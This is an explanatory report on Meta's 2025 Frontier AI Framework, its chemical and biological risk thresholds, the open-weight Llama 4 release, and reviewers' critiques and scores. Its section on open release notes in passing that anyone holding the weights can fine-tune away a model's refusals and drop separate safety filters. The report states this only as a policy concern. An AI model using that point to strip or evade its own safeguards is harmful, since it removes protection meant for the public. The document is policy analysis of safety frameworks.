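# Meta's 2025 biological risk thresholds and the Llama 4 release: how outside reviewers judged them

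## What did Meta promise in 2025, and what was Llama 4?

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds a family of large language models called Llama. On 3 February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on when the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical and biological weapons would stop it from releasing a model or developing it further. On 5 April 2025 it released Llama 4, the first new generation of Llama models under that policy, and let the public download the models.

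### Open-weight release

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a paid interface can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer gives up those controls on release and cannot recall the copies.

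Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, which is usually called malicious fine-tuning. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, and Meta cannot stop whoever runs the model from leaving them out. Meta's model card for Llama 4, a short document describing the model's training, testing and limits, recommends several such filters to developers, according to the copy in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

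Meta answered objections to open release in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework. The company argued that open release gives people free use of expensive technology, increases competition and secures American leadership, and it called open sourcing "not optional". It also argued on safety grounds that outside researchers can examine an open model for themselves, and that their findings improve the developer's own estimate of the risk. That is true, but the findings arrive after the release. Because an open model cannot be recalled, the checks made before release matter most, and the framework was Meta's public account of those checks.

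### The Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities or risks trigger which precautions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. By March 2025 twelve companies, including Meta, had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of them, the developer sets a level of capability or risk in advance, tests its models against that level, and commits to guarding the weights more closely, restricting use or halting work if a model reaches it. Setting the level early matters because, by the time a finished model is waiting for release, the company has spent a great deal on it and has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favorably.

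Meta published its framework because it had promised to. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Meta, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended open release in a statement for the occasion, calling wide access to the technology essential for innovation.

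*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) sets out voluntary but fairly specific commitments. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to give examples of situations that would cross them. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. They also agree to report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or disproportionately expose sensitive commercial information. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. Much of the later argument about Meta concerns whether its thresholds met that condition.

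Meta published its framework about a week before the deadline. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), an American advocacy group's response published three days later, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it "a refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open models.

### From outcomes to risk levels

In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) based its thresholds on potential harms. Some other developers base theirs on capabilities, requiring a certain protection once a model can do a certain thing. Meta first named a set of catastrophic outcomes, which are large-scale and possibly irreversible harms that it must try to prevent. For each outcome, it wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how a given kind of actor could use a model to complete an essential part of the path to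 that outcome. It then listed enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for the scenario to work. Meta tests models for those abilities and uses the results to help place each model at one of three risk levels.

Meta gave two reasons for working in this order. First, capabilities change quickly while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same, so thresholds tied to outcomes should last longer. Second, the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, and Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it has a particular ability. So no biology exam score by itself puts a model over a threshold, because Meta must also judge what somebody could do with the model.

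An outcome had to satisfy four criteria before Meta would include it:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and can simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic.** The effects would be devastating, on a large scale and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring the outcome about as described, at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using existing tools and resources.
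- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The catastrophic effects follow at once, or become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The net-new criterion requires Meta to compare outcomes with what is already possible when it chooses which ones to list, before anyone has tested a model. That baseline keeps changing, because every release by every developer adds to the existing tools. Meta reserved the right to drop outcomes that no longer met the criteria, and to add others as the technology or the threats changed.

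Six outcomes passed, three for cybersecurity and three for chemical and biological weapons. The list does not include nuclear or radiological weapons, or the loss of human control over an AI system. The three chemical and biological outcomes differ mainly in who the actor is and how destructive the weapon would be.

CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one of its two threat scenarios, a small group gains enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex work in chemistry or biology. In the other, such a group can reliably carry out difficult laboratory procedures. The example capabilities for CB 1 include graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical material for untrained readers.

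CB 2 covers the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled actors. In its scenarios, well-resourced groups either obtain and produce such an agent or bring a lesser one up to the same level. CB 3 covers the development by highly skilled actors of a high-impact biological weapon with new properties. In its single scenario, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" that work. Only CB 1 includes chemical weapons. The example capabilities for both CB 2 and CB 3 are PhD-level proficiency and, in most scenarios, the use of specialised software for biological design.

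These are only examples. Meta withheld the steps within each scenario and the full list of enabling capabilities, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency against security. That is a fair reason in this field, because a detailed list of missing steps could help someone who wants to do harm. But without these details, outsiders cannot tell which set of abilities, at what standard, would meet a threshold.

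The framework's logic depends heavily on the word "essential" in its definition of a threat scenario. Meta reasoned that causing a catastrophe is a long process and that much of it has nothing to do with AI. Each scenario therefore covers one essential part of that process. If a model does not enable someone to complete that part, it cannot bring about the catastrophe by that route. This inference holds as long as the chosen part really is essential and the test of it is sound.

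Two of the three risk levels depend on uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with a model than without it. An uplift study measures this by comparing a group given the model with a group given only existing resources. Meta counts textbooks, the internet and existing AI models among those resources.

| Risk level | When a model belongs there | What Meta said it would do | Who has access |
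|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the release strategy |
| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Do not release; bring the risk down to Moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and no mitigation removes that risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

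"Uniquely enable" means that the scenario would not occur without this model. Read literally, the table leaves out a model that lets somebody carry out a threat scenario when a rival's model would do the same. Such a model is not Critical, because it does not uniquely enable the scenario, and it is not High, because High covers only models that fall short of enabling one. Meta may well have meant to treat it as High, but the wording does not make that clear.

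If a model reaches the Critical level, Meta pauses development while it tries to reduce the risk and looks for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and tests the model again, and the model can then drop to High. If it finds none, development stays paused until adequate mitigations exist. A company can defend this procedure by arguing that it shouldn't have to abandon a model when the catastrophe is still out of reach. But the procedure also means that Meta may respond to a model crossing the top threshold by revising the thresholds. The revision would let Meta continue developing the model but not release it, since the framework also bars the release of High models.

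Reducing a model's risk from High to Moderate is harder for an open-weight developer than for others. Meta's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, misuse filtering, screening users by location and against sanctions lists, and staged release. Of these, only fine-tuning is built into the downloaded file, and further training can undo it. Filtering and screening require someone to control the service. For a model meant for free download, the test result before mitigation therefore nearly determines the final risk rating, provided that testers account for the removal of safeguards. Meta did say that it would prepare models for testing with the tools a particular threat actor might use to enhance them, and that its evaluations would account for the planned type of release.

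### Who decides, and about which models

Meta itself decides whether to release a model. After testing and mitigation, staff assess the risk that remains. The relevant research or product teams review that assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then requests more testing, requires further mitigations or approves the release. Outside experts may take part "where appropriate", but no outside body has to agree. Meta explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was too weak to support a fixed metric for uplift, so senior decision-makers approve the final judgement after experts have deliberated. For any model below Critical, the company also weighs the benefits of release against the risks.

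It is unclear which models Meta's framework covers. In the introduction, Meta applied it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments. The definitions at the end limit frontier AI to models that exceed those capabilities. Under that narrower definition, the policy would not cover a model that only matched its rivals.

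When Meta published the thresholds, it said it planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers, but it did not commit to announcing each model's risk level.

The surviving text of Meta's framework is numbered version 1.1, but any changes from the first posting were probably minor. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, written about a week before the Paris summit, reproduces all six outcomes, and Sohail quotes the passage on threat modelling in *Meta Has Mentioned In A New Policy Document Titled 'Frontier AI Framework'*. Both match version 1.1 almost word for word. Meta also described version 1.1 as the first iteration of the framework, and in the 2026 rewrite, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it counted the new document as the second.

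### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 two months after the framework, in two downloadable versions named Scout and Maverick. Both accept text and images and produce text and computer code. They use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model contains many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each fragment of text. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time, which makes them cheaper to run. According to Microsoft's copy of the model card, a compressed Scout fits on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip, and a compressed Maverick fits on a single server. Someone with modest funds could therefore run either model without any company monitoring how they used it.

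Llama 4 improved considerably on the previous generation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Maverick scored 69.8% and Scout 57.2%, compared with 49.0% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The test covers general scientific knowledge and has no direct bearing on weapons, but the scores show why a framework that lists graduate-level knowledge among its enabling capabilities had become relevant to Llama.

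Meta calls its models open source. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents on Llama 4, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disputes the label because of restrictions in the licence. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta. The licence also grants no rights in the Llama 4 models to individuals or companies based in the European Union, although people there may use products built on them. These restrictions would do little to stop someone planning an attack, who is unlikely to care about breaking a licence.

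When Meta released Scout and Maverick, it also announced a much larger third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active at once. Meta called it a "teacher" and said it had trained Maverick from Behemoth by distillation, in which a smaller model learns partly from a larger one's outputs. Some of what Behemoth had learned therefore reached the public through Maverick.

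Meta did not release Behemoth in the months after announcing it. In January 2026 *The Llama 4 Herd* still described it as a previewed model, and the survey's list of downloadable Llama 4 files included Scout and Maverick but not Behemoth. By July 2026 Meta was updating a different line of models, called Muse Spark, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Reviewers judging the release against the 2025 thresholds could therefore examine only Scout and Maverick. Meta's promise to stop development would have covered Behemoth during training if it counted as a frontier model, but that kind of promise is much harder to check from outside.

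### What reviewers wanted to know

Much of the criticism of the framework began with doubt about whether any model could ever trigger the thresholds. Center for AI Policy questioned the word "uniquely". It found no clear answer in the text on whether the threshold would still apply if another model could enable the same attack, or if a small group of human experts could manage it unaided. The group also objected that a model had to show all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so a model that helped greatly with a single important step might escape the stricter measures. This objection is stronger against the Critical level than against High, where significant uplift is enough.

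The forum review *Meta Frontier AI Framework* was more generous on one point. It interpreted Meta as saying, for the most part, that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. But it also argued that Meta could easily get around its promise to stop development. Because a model is Critical only if nobody can mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", Meta could continue development by proposing a narrower deployment, or safeguards so heavy that they made the model much less useful. The review also argued that the definition of uplift contains a loophole, because a company that counts existing AI models among existing resources may release a new model that is just as dangerous as those models.

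Reviewers also asked whether Meta would apply its thresholds at all. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, while welcoming them in the UK Government announcement, said that regulation would have to accompany them. The Center for AI Policy noted in February 2025 that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework, and warned that the temptation of profit and prestige would be strongest just when a product was ready. For Llama 4, outsiders had to rely mainly on the model card to judge whether Meta had applied the thresholds, and the card describes its chemical and biological testing in one short paragraph.

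## What would testing have to show for a model to cross a threshold?

Meta's framework sets out a sequence of checks for biological risk, each of which can lead to closer checks. Meta's staff then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, with no fixed pass mark. Whether a model such as Llama 4 could cross one depends on the outcome of each check and on how the staff interpret "uniquely enable" and "significant uplift" at the end.

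### The sequence of tests

Before a model exists, Meta chooses a reference class, a set of its own and other companies' models that it expects the new one to resemble in abilities, uses and computing needs. It then tracks the new model against that class throughout development. If Meta expects the model to go well beyond anything available, it also holds a threat modelling exercise in advance, in which experts look for new routes to a catastrophe. A model that Meta expects only to keep up with its rivals does not trigger this exercise, although the company also holds such exercises periodically.

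Meta first runs an "absence validation test" on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through development. For each threat scenario, testers check whether the model has the enabling capabilities and performs well enough on them to make the scenario possible. For the CB 1 scenario about laboratory work, Meta's examples of these capabilities are reproducing complete protocols for complex biological experiments and interpreting scientific data such as images. If the model falls short, Meta continues to train and monitor it, and typically repeats the tests near the end of training.

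A test of this kind gives much better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that cannot answer graduate-level biology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through advanced laboratory work, so a clear failure is reassuring if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. A high score shows that the model knows the material, but not whether an untrained person could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

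The Center for AI Policy objected to requiring that a model have every enabling capability. That objection applies at this stage because a person working with a model brings some abilities of their own. Someone who can interpret their own laboratory images does not need a model that can, so a tester who stops because the model reads images badly has stopped too early.

A model that lacks one capability could still end up in an uplift study. Meta uses the reference class and the early results together to decide which models to examine more closely. That examination "may include" uplift studies, and Meta relies on it to tell High models from Moderate ones. Meta also begins red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful help from the model, once performance in chemistry or biology reaches certain levels. However, the framework does not require Meta to run an uplift study, and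 Meta did not publish the levels that start the red teaming.

If the model has all the capabilities, Meta runs further evaluations to determine whether it would enable the scenario. It may then consider what the attack would cost and whether the attackers could get computing power, restricted materials or laboratory space. This is reasonable because a real group would face those obstacles, but two testers with identical results could rate a model differently because they disagree about how easily somebody could rent a laboratory.

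An uplift study is the most direct evidence available at this stage, but interpreting it still takes considerable judgement. Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and 20 attempt it without. Six of those with the model succeed, against two of the others. The success rate has tripled, yet if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, 30% and 10%, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. But somebody would still have to judge whether a rise from 10% to 30% is "significant" when the real task is part of a weapons programme, because a statistical test can't determine that.

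As with uplift, Meta sets no fixed metric for the first tests, which cover the enabling capabilities. Meta explains in another footnote that current evaluations cannot support fixed numbers for "sufficient performance" on these capabilities, so experts deliberate to judge whether a model's performance is sufficient.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, took a similar view of the science. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a threshold, that developers should therefore combine several kinds of evidence, and that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Three months earlier, its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) had listed as an open question for the field how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

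The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to treat any one score as proof of danger, but a weaker reason for publishing no figures at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that undefined words such as "significant" and "meaningful" invite subjective readings, which can shift as models improve. The review is about cyberattack thresholds, and it found that Meta had included a number in one of its cyber scenarios, which concerns software flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. None of Meta's chemical and biological scenarios contains a comparable figure.

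Meta could have published provisional scores that would require it to run an uplift study, without claiming that those scores marked the point at which a model becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls for something similar. It assesses twelve companies partly on whether their thresholds correspond to the tests they run, so that as little as possible depends on discretion.

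The sequence can also be short. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an automated assessment of the cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks of a model built to write and reason about computer code. Based on the results, Meta rated the model Moderate and released its weights. That may be enough for a specialised model with little ability in biology, because a test for the absence of a capability is most convincing when the capability is obviously absent. A general model with strong scores in science would need more testing.

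### What "uniquely enable" requires

A model that appears to enable a threat scenario counts as Critical only if it is unique in doing so. In the appendix to its framework, Meta calls such a model "an essential controlling factor", and the test is whether the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Testers must therefore compare the world with and without the model, keeping everything else the same, including the availability of other companies' models.

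Suppose two developers have built equally capable models, A and B. A threat scenario requires a group of novices to complete a difficult task. Out of 100 such groups, 2 succeed using textbooks, the internet and older AI models. Access to A raises that number to 60, and so does access to B, but groups with both do no better than groups with one. These numbers are invented. The table shows the result A's developer would reach in three different situations.

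| Situation when A's developer runs the test | Groups that succeed without A | Groups that succeed with A | Does A uniquely enable the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model exists | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Yes, if 2 in 100 counts as "would not occur" |
| Anyone can download B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | No |
| B exists, but only behind safeguards that mostly work | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Only if 10 in 100 counts as "would not occur" |

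If anyone can download B, removing A changes nothing, because the groups would use B instead. B's developer can make the same argument about A, so both companies can truthfully report that their models are not unique, even though 58 more groups in every 100 succeed than would if neither model existed. More developers make the problem worse, because each can cite any other model of equal ability in the same way.

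The order of release also matters. If A is ready first, its developer finds no substitute and must stop. If A is already public when B's developer runs its test, that developer may continue. If both models are finished but unreleased, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do, because "would not occur" refers to the future. Each company could cite the other's coming release and conclude that its own model makes no difference.

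This partly answers the questions that the Center for AI Policy raised about the word. Read literally, the definition does not treat a model as unique if the attackers could use a rival's model instead. Human experts count against uniqueness only if they are available to the group in question. CB 1 concerns people of low or moderate skill, and a model can still be indispensable to a group that cannot recruit a trained biologist.

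A model could meet the test if it were clearly ahead of every other model, or if it were the only one at its level of ability without effective safeguards. The second possibility matters for Meta because a closed model that refuses dangerous requests and whose owner watches for misuse is a poor substitute for an equally capable open-weight model. A developer that trails the best closed models might still be the first to release a freely modifiable model that enables a threat scenario. Meta did not specify whether it would count a rival model with safeguards at its full ability or at the level an attacker could reach in practice. In the example, the success rate without A is 60 in 100 if the rival is counted at full ability and 10 in 100 if it is counted at the level an attacker could reach.

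The definition is also all-or-nothing, while success in a laboratory is a matter of probability. If 2 in 100 groups succeed without the model, then strictly speaking the scenario does occur without it, and no model's contribution could ever count as unique. A sensible tester would treat 2 in 100 as near enough to zero, but it is unclear whether the same tester would accept 10 or 20. Jackson and colleagues object to hard cut-offs of this kind in companies' cyber thresholds and recommend estimating how likely each outcome is. Their objection applies equally here, since Meta's testers would need some probability in mind to apply the word "would".

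Another reading makes the Critical threshold easy to reach. Under Meta's net-new criterion, an outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of actor involved. If a model only makes an attack cheaper, one could say that it uniquely enables the attack at a price where it was previously impossible. This argument works best for the cyber scenarios, most of which mention cost. Among the biological scenarios, it has some force for CB 3, in which a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" its work. A model that provides meaningful acceleration has enabled that whole scenario, which leaves little difference between significant uplift and enabling. Meta's wording can therefore support either a very strict or a very lax Critical threshold, and the framework gives staff no rule for choosing between them.

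In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear how Meta applies the phrase "this particular model". Much of the brief is about policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The problems they find with checking whether a competitor has done so also apply to uniqueness, because Meta would have to know what its rivals' models can do and how well their safeguards work.

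It is hard to find out how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards it has. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. What a competitor publishes may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable with Meta's own. Some safeguards are invisible from outside, and companies keep others confidential. Some mistakes would also be convenient for Meta, because if it overestimates a rival's model or underestimates that model's safeguards, it will conclude that its own model is not unique and may go on developing it.

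A good uplift study could answer part of the question. Meta's definition allows the control group to use existing AI models, so organisers could give that group the strongest models available, configured as a determined attacker would configure them, and then measure what the new model adds. The study would overstate that addition if the control group used an outdated or badly prompted model, and understate it if the group used a rival's model stripped of safeguards that real attackers could not remove.

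Even a well-designed study's findings apply only to the time it was done, but an open-weight model stays available indefinitely while other models change. People may also combine models, and Williams and colleagues point out that two with slightly different strengths might do more harm together than either could alone. Under Meta's definition, a scenario that needs both models would not occur if either were missing, so each would be unique. A team testing only its own model in isolation would miss this.

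### The way down from Critical

A Critical model can still move down to High if Meta finds another barrier to the catastrophe and adds it to the framework. This reasoning is sound in principle. For example, a catastrophe might require both the scientific knowledge behind a weapon and the ability to produce it, while the framework tests only for the knowledge. A model that supplied the knowledge would uniquely enable the scenario as written. But if the group using it still could not produce the weapon, it could not cause the catastrophe, and Meta could argue that it had defined the scenario too narrowly.

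By definition, a High model does not enable any threat scenario that Meta has identified as "potentially sufficient" for the catastrophic outcome. The model in this example still enables the original scenario, so it qualifies as High only if Meta concludes that the newly identified barrier means the original scenario was not sufficient. The revision therefore adds an item to a list and also changes the status of the scenario that the model has just met.

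Meta would probably find such a barrier often in biology. The Frontier Model Forum observes that information alone may not get anyone past the practical requirements of a biological weapon, such as a laboratory and dangerous materials. A language model supplies only information, so physical obstacles of this kind would usually remain in the CB 1 scenario about acquiring scientific and operational capabilities, and Meta could add them. Meta would have less room to do this in the CB 2 scenario, in which a well-resourced group obtains an agent and scales up production, because that scenario already includes much of the physical work.

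How Meta uses the exit determines whether it is a fault. A physical barrier can be real, and ignoring one would overstate the danger. But Meta would begin this particular search only after a model had met the top threshold, when development had already stopped and the incentive to find a barrier was strongest. It set no limit on how many times it could repeat the search and no standard for how long a barrier had to last. A shortage of laboratory skill might protect the public for a decade, but a shortage of equipment that companies make more cheaply every year might not.

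### Could a model ever trigger the thresholds?

Together, these problems suggest that, for a company with close competitors, only a model well ahead of its available substitutes would be likely to reach the Critical level, and it might not stay there long. A rival's model can mean that Meta's no longer meets the uniqueness requirement, and a newly found barrier can move a Critical model down. The forum review *Meta Frontier AI Framework* also argued that Meta can avoid its promise to stop development by proposing a narrower deployment.

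Meta can withhold a model without finding it Critical, so this is not a fair description of the whole framework. Significant uplift is enough for a High rating, and Meta will not release a model rated High. In the invented example, A raises the number of successful groups from 2 to 60 when no comparable model exists. Few experts would hesitate to call that increase significant, and A's developer would not have to prove uniqueness before keeping the weights private.

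Meta's table leaves out models that enable a scenario, but not uniquely. Elsewhere in the document, Meta wrote that it will not release a model externally if evaluations show that it gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome, and it made no exception for models that go further and enable a scenario. The most natural reading is that the ban on release covers them too. Under that reading, whether a model uniquely enables a scenario determines whether Meta must stop developing it, but does not directly affect whether the public may download it. Meta kept "uniquely enable" in its 2026 rewrite, but only as one of two ways for a model to reach Critical.

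The High threshold has its own weakness, which is that the control group may use existing AI models. If anyone can download model B and the control group uses it, model A adds nothing and its developer can call it Moderate. If the control group has only books and a search engine, model A gives an uplift of 58 groups in 100 and must stay private. The choice of baseline can therefore keep a model below High, much as the existence of a rival can keep it from counting as unique.

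A rival model rules out uniqueness more easily than it rules out High. Suppose B is weaker than A and lets 30 groups succeed. The scenario now occurs without A, so A cannot be unique, but A still doubles the success rate, which experts could well call significant. The baseline also consists of *existing* resources, so a company that follows the text cannot discount its own model because it expects a competitor to release something similar next month. A rival removes the case for High only if it is already available and nearly as good.

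For example, Meta released its code model because it concluded that the model posed no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". Meta was comparing the model with other models, so its conclusion does not show how much the model would help a person compared with having no AI at all.

Meta's discretion further weakens the High threshold. Its experts decide whether early results justify an uplift study, what the control group may use, and how large a difference counts. On a literal reading, Meta also weighs benefits against risks for High models, although the table rules out releasing them. Williams and colleagues suggest that counting the benefits may make Meta more inclined to conclude that it can deploy a model with lighter safeguards.

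This would make it hard for an outsider to show that Meta's staff had decided wrongly, though it doesn't imply that they would decide in bad faith. Stelling and colleagues say of most of the companies they reviewed that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but that it limits what outsiders can assess before harm appears. A clear breach would require something like a published study showing a large uplift, followed by the model's release. If Meta ran no such study, or ran one and didn't publish it, outsiders would have little evidence against a Moderate rating, and a model could meet the High threshold without their being able to tell.

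### Outcomes or capabilities?

Meta might have avoided these difficulties by basing its thresholds on capabilities, as some other developers do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes such a policy as allowing a developer to go ahead if its model is below the threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safeguards are in place. The developer does not have to show that the model would cause any particular catastrophe.

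Besides the durability of outcomes and the dual use of knowledge, Meta had two more reasons for starting from outcomes. It wanted to concentrate on the most urgent ones rather than spread its effort over "theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might never pose, and it wanted to avoid holding back useful models.

The Frontier Model Forum saw merit in each approach when it compared biological thresholds. It credited outcome-based thresholds with connecting a model's abilities directly to real-world harm, but warned that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. Capability thresholds are easier to measure than estimates of risk, and most companies use them, but they are a less direct guide to eventual harm. The Forum noted in its earlier paper that a developer relying on them alone may overlook how people will use the model after release. The most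 direct method would be to set a maximum probability of a given harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's long accident records.

How well outcome-based thresholds work depends largely on whether a company identifies the right scenarios in advance. When it does, the thresholds focus on real danger without restricting harmless expertise. But a model could enable a catastrophe by a route the company missed without meeting any threshold, whereas a limit on the underlying ability might have caught it. Meta's periodic threat modelling exercises reduce this problem, but they also rely on the company to foresee the right scenarios.

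In practice the two approaches overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes most frameworks, including Meta's, as having two stages. A developer first checks for enabling capabilities, then judges whether it can safely deploy or further train a model that has them. On this account, Meta's absence test is itself a capability threshold, and its three risk levels belong to the second stage.

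Meta could have specified more without giving up its approach, as Anthropic did in its policy of the time, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Testers were to compare full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and to assume that the attackers had funding and up to a year to work. What counted as "significantly" was a matter of judgement there too, but Anthropic fixed the attackers' time and the resources for comparison before testing began, while Meta left both to be decided for each model.

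## How did analysts and trackers rate the framework?

Reviewers mostly placed Meta's framework in the middle of an industry that they rated poorly as a whole. They credited Meta with naming the disasters it wanted to prevent and describing how a model might contribute to them. But they complained that the thresholds were too vague and so high that models would rarely reach them, and that nobody outside the company checked how Meta applied them. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others, because a precise threshold can still be too high, and a well-placed one does little good if only the company judges whether a model has crossed it.

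### First reactions

In its response of 6 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy questioned the word "uniquely" and objected to the framework's scope. Meta considered only the misuse of models by people, which the group found strange when experts expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to become a major trend. The group credited Meta with considering both states and other groups as possible attackers, while other companies often considered only geopolitical rivals. It also commended Meta for keeping the promise it made in Seoul.

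The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, tracked all sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments. On 19 February it announced that ten of them, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The announcement did not give Meta's grade or identify the component Meta had missed.

The Center for AI Policy and the Midas Project probably applied different standards. The Center for AI Policy credited Meta with publishing thresholds at all, while the Midas Project assessed each part of the commitment and found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete. Both verdicts are defensible because the signatories had agreed to publish thresholds and had also accepted that outsiders should be able to assess whether a company had breached them.

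A harsher review followed in the spring. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five companies' policies. It appeared in a series hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presents the pieces as their authors' own views. The three believe that anyone who built a superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster, but they argue that readers can see the gaps in the policies without sharing that belief. They wanted each company to estimate the total risk it was creating, including from unforeseen dangers, and to stop if that risk exceeded the expected benefits. None of the five policies met this standard. The essay focuses on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks the three considered stronger, and covers Meta in an appendix, where they began by praising the company for explicitly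 laying out conditions for a halt.

### How the graders scored the text

The most detailed assessment came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In the review they published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions and gave each dimension equal weight:

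- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, the thresholds that show when a model is approaching that limit, and the commitment to stop if safeguards fall short.
- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards and continued monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

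Companies could score from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment, on each criterion. A score of 25% meant the company had partially addressed the criterion, and 50% meant it had addressed it moderately well. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

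| Developer | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Governance | Treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 17% | 16% | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Best practice found on every criterion | 39% | 47% | 75% | 54% | 54% |

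Meta came fourth overall, behind G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Meta came second on analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds, and fell below the median on treatment and governance. The last row shows that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Because those practices were already in use, the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard borrowed from nuclear engineering.

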